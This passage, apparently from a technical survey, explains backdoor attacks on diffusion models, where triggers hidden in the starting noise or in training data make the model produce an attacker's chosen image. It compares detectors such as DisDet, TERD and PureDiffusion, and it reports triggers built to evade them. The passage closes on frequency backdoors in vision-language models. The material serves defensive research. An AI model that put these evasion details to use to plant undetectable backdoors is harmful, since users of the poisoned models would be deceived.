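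An attacker who poisons training sets might use AntiPure's approach to make a purifier add artefacts to the pictures it is supposed to clean. The finding about encoders suggests that a purifier working directly on pixels would be harder to exploit this way than one based on a latent diffusion model.

### When the trigger is in the noise

A diffusion model normally starts from Gaussian noise. In the BadDiffusion and TrojDiff attacks, the attacker trains the model to produce a chosen image, or images of a chosen class, when the starting noise contains a trigger. Without the trigger, the model still generates normal images. This attacker controls the training procedure, whereas the attacker in the running case only contributes images.

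Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *TERD* that input detectors such as the 2021 DCT detector don't work for these models because the inputs are noise instead of natural pictures. Clean Gaussian noise has a flat spectrum, so a detector that expects weak high frequencies would probably flag all of it. But the defender does know the exact distribution of clean inputs, which is not the case with photographs.

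A company that runs a generator may not need a detector for this attack if its own software always draws the starting noise, because users then cannot insert the trigger. Detection matters when users can supply the noise, or when the company does not trust the code that came with the model.

### DisDet compares histograms

Sui, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *DisDet*, test whether the values in the input noise follow the expected bell curve. In the attacks they study, the triggered noise is

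$$x=(1-\gamma)\,\delta+\gamma\,\varepsilon$$

where δ is the trigger, ε is standard Gaussian noise and γ sets the proportions. Their detector sorts the values into 50 ranges, or bins, and compares the result with a histogram of clean noise. If p and q are the shares of values in each bin for the suspect and clean noise, the score is

$$D(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{50}p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the histograms match. Even clean samples differ slightly by chance, so DisDet flags an input only if its score is at least three standard deviations above the clean average.

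| Starting noise | Average score, CIFAR-10 | Average score, CelebA faces | Inputs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.031 | 0.007 | 99.8% |
| TrojDiff trigger | 0.183 | 0.165 | 0% |
| BadDiffusion trigger | 0.269 | 0.260 | 0% |
| Trigger designed to pass DisDet | 0.025 | 0.007 | 99.8–99.9% |
| *Threshold* | *0.067* | *0.016* | |

DisDet detects every fixed trigger and flags only 0.2% of clean inputs, but a trigger that Sui and colleagues designed themselves evades it almost every time. That trigger still produced the attacker's chosen image in more than 99% of attempts. When the attacker wanted any image from a chosen class, it succeeded 80% to 86% of the time, about 7 to 11 percentage points less often than TrojDiff's fixed trigger did without a detector.

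The designed trigger can pass because a histogram does not record where each value is. Sorting the values of clean Gaussian noise from dark to light across the picture would produce an obvious gradient with the same histogram.

A DCT would reveal that gradient. The orthonormal DCT turns independent standard Gaussian values into coefficients with the same distribution, so the defender knows how much energy to expect in any frequency band. In 32 by 32 pixel colour noise, the 363 coefficients with both indices in the lowest third should have a total energy of about 363, with a standard deviation of 27. The sorted noise would have far more energy in those coefficients. An attacker could respond by designing a trigger with a flat spectrum as well as a Gaussian histogram.

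Comparing several inputs would be harder to evade. The designed trigger uses γ = 0.6, so fresh noise supplies only 0.36 of the variance, and the fixed trigger must supply roughly the other 0.64 to match a standard Gaussian histogram. Two inputs with the same trigger would have a correlation of about 0.64, while the correlation between two independent noise samples of this size is rarely more than 0.05 from zero. A service that kept earlier inputs could detect the repeated pattern, but it would need at least two triggered inputs from the same attack.

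### TERD recovers the trigger first

TERD starts from the suspect model instead of a single input. A backdoored model has learned to respond to a particular pattern in the noise, so TERD searches for a pattern that gives unusually consistent prediction errors across different noise samples. It first estimates the pattern using random noise in place of the attacker's unknown target image, then refines the estimate using images the model generates from it.

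Let r̂ be the recovered trigger. For attacks that add a trigger to noise of normal strength, TERD compares two Gaussian distributions with the same spread, one centred on zero and the other on r̂. The difference between the logarithms of their likelihoods is

$$-\tfrac12\|x-\hat r\|^2+\tfrac12\|x\|^2=\hat r\cdot x-\tfrac12\|\hat r\|^2$$

TERD flags x when x is closer to the recovered trigger than to zero. Applying an orthonormal DCT first would not change whether TERD flags x.

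The formula also shows how accurately TERD has to recover the trigger. If the true trigger is r, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z, then

$$\text{false-positive rate}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\|\hat r\|}{2}\right),\qquad \text{detection rate}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|r\|^2-\|\hat r-r\|^2}{2\|\hat r\|}\right)$$

With perfect recovery, both error rates would be about 3 in 10 million for a trigger of length 10 and 16% for a trigger of length 2. The detection rate falls below 50% if the recovery error is larger than the trigger.

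Mo and colleagues report that TERD made no errors on 50,000 inputs in any of their main tests, which covered BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and a related attack, VillanDiffusion. It also separated all the clean models from the backdoored ones by checking whether the recovered trigger was close to zero. Recovering the trigger took 11 to 24 minutes on CIFAR-10, and checking each input took less than 0.003 seconds.

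TERD was also tested against an adaptive attack that weakens the trigger. It began to fail when the TrojDiff trigger was scaled to a tenth of its strength, but the model then produced much worse pictures from clean noise. This supports the defence against weak triggers, but a trigger can also imitate Gaussian noise without being weak. The trigger designed to pass DisDet would have a length of about 44 in a CIFAR-10 picture, long enough for TERD's input test to detect easily if TERD recovered the trigger accurately.

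### Triggers that are harder to recover

TERD's main weakness appears to be recovering the trigger. Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, compared TERD with their own method, PureDiffusion, on 100 clean and 200 backdoored models. PureDiffusion uses evidence from many denoising steps to recover the trigger. The harder triggers in their test included warning signs and a large stop sign. Each cell gives the share of backdoored models that the method identified.

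| Attack | TERD, usual triggers | TERD, harder triggers | PureDiffusion, harder triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 96.2% | 11.7% | 92.6% |
| TrojDiff | 92.5% | 65.5% | 98.3% |
| VillanDiffusion | 88.9% | 5.8% | 76.2% |

Truong and Le chose the harder triggers and had a reason to show TERD's limits, so these rates may not be typical. The drop is still large enough to cast doubt on perfect detection as a general result.

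They also tested triggers constrained to resemble Gaussian noise. A check based on TERD's comparison between the recovered trigger and clean noise identified only 23.7% of the backdoored models. A second check, which looks for unusually similar outputs when the recovered trigger is present, identified 96.5%. When the attacker used three target images, the second check identified only 52.5% of the models because the outputs varied more. The first check identified 97.1% of those models.

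PureDiffusion flags a model if either check does, and Truong and Le report that it found 97% of the models with near-Gaussian triggers. Used separately, the two checks wrongly flagged 7.1% and 1.8% of clean models, so the combination should wrongly flag at least 7.1%, but they report 0.8%. The thresholds may have differed between tests, or one of the numbers may be wrong.

None of these noise tests detects triggers in the text prompt. In some attacks on text-to-image models, an unusual character in the prompt activates the backdoor while the starting noise remains Gaussian.

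### Vision-language models

*FreqDoor* (September 2026) extends research on frequency-based backdoors to vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and return text. As with classifiers, the input is a natural picture, so a defender can use the same image detectors and filters. The output is text, so it contains no upsampling traces or blur.

Filtering may still degrade these models' performance more than an ordinary classifier's, because people often ask them to read documents, labels or screenshots, and small lettering depends on high frequencies. Hard edges could also cause false alarms, as they may have with traffic signs. A defender would need to measure both effects on pictures containing text, since results on CIFAR-10 photographs provide little evidence about either.
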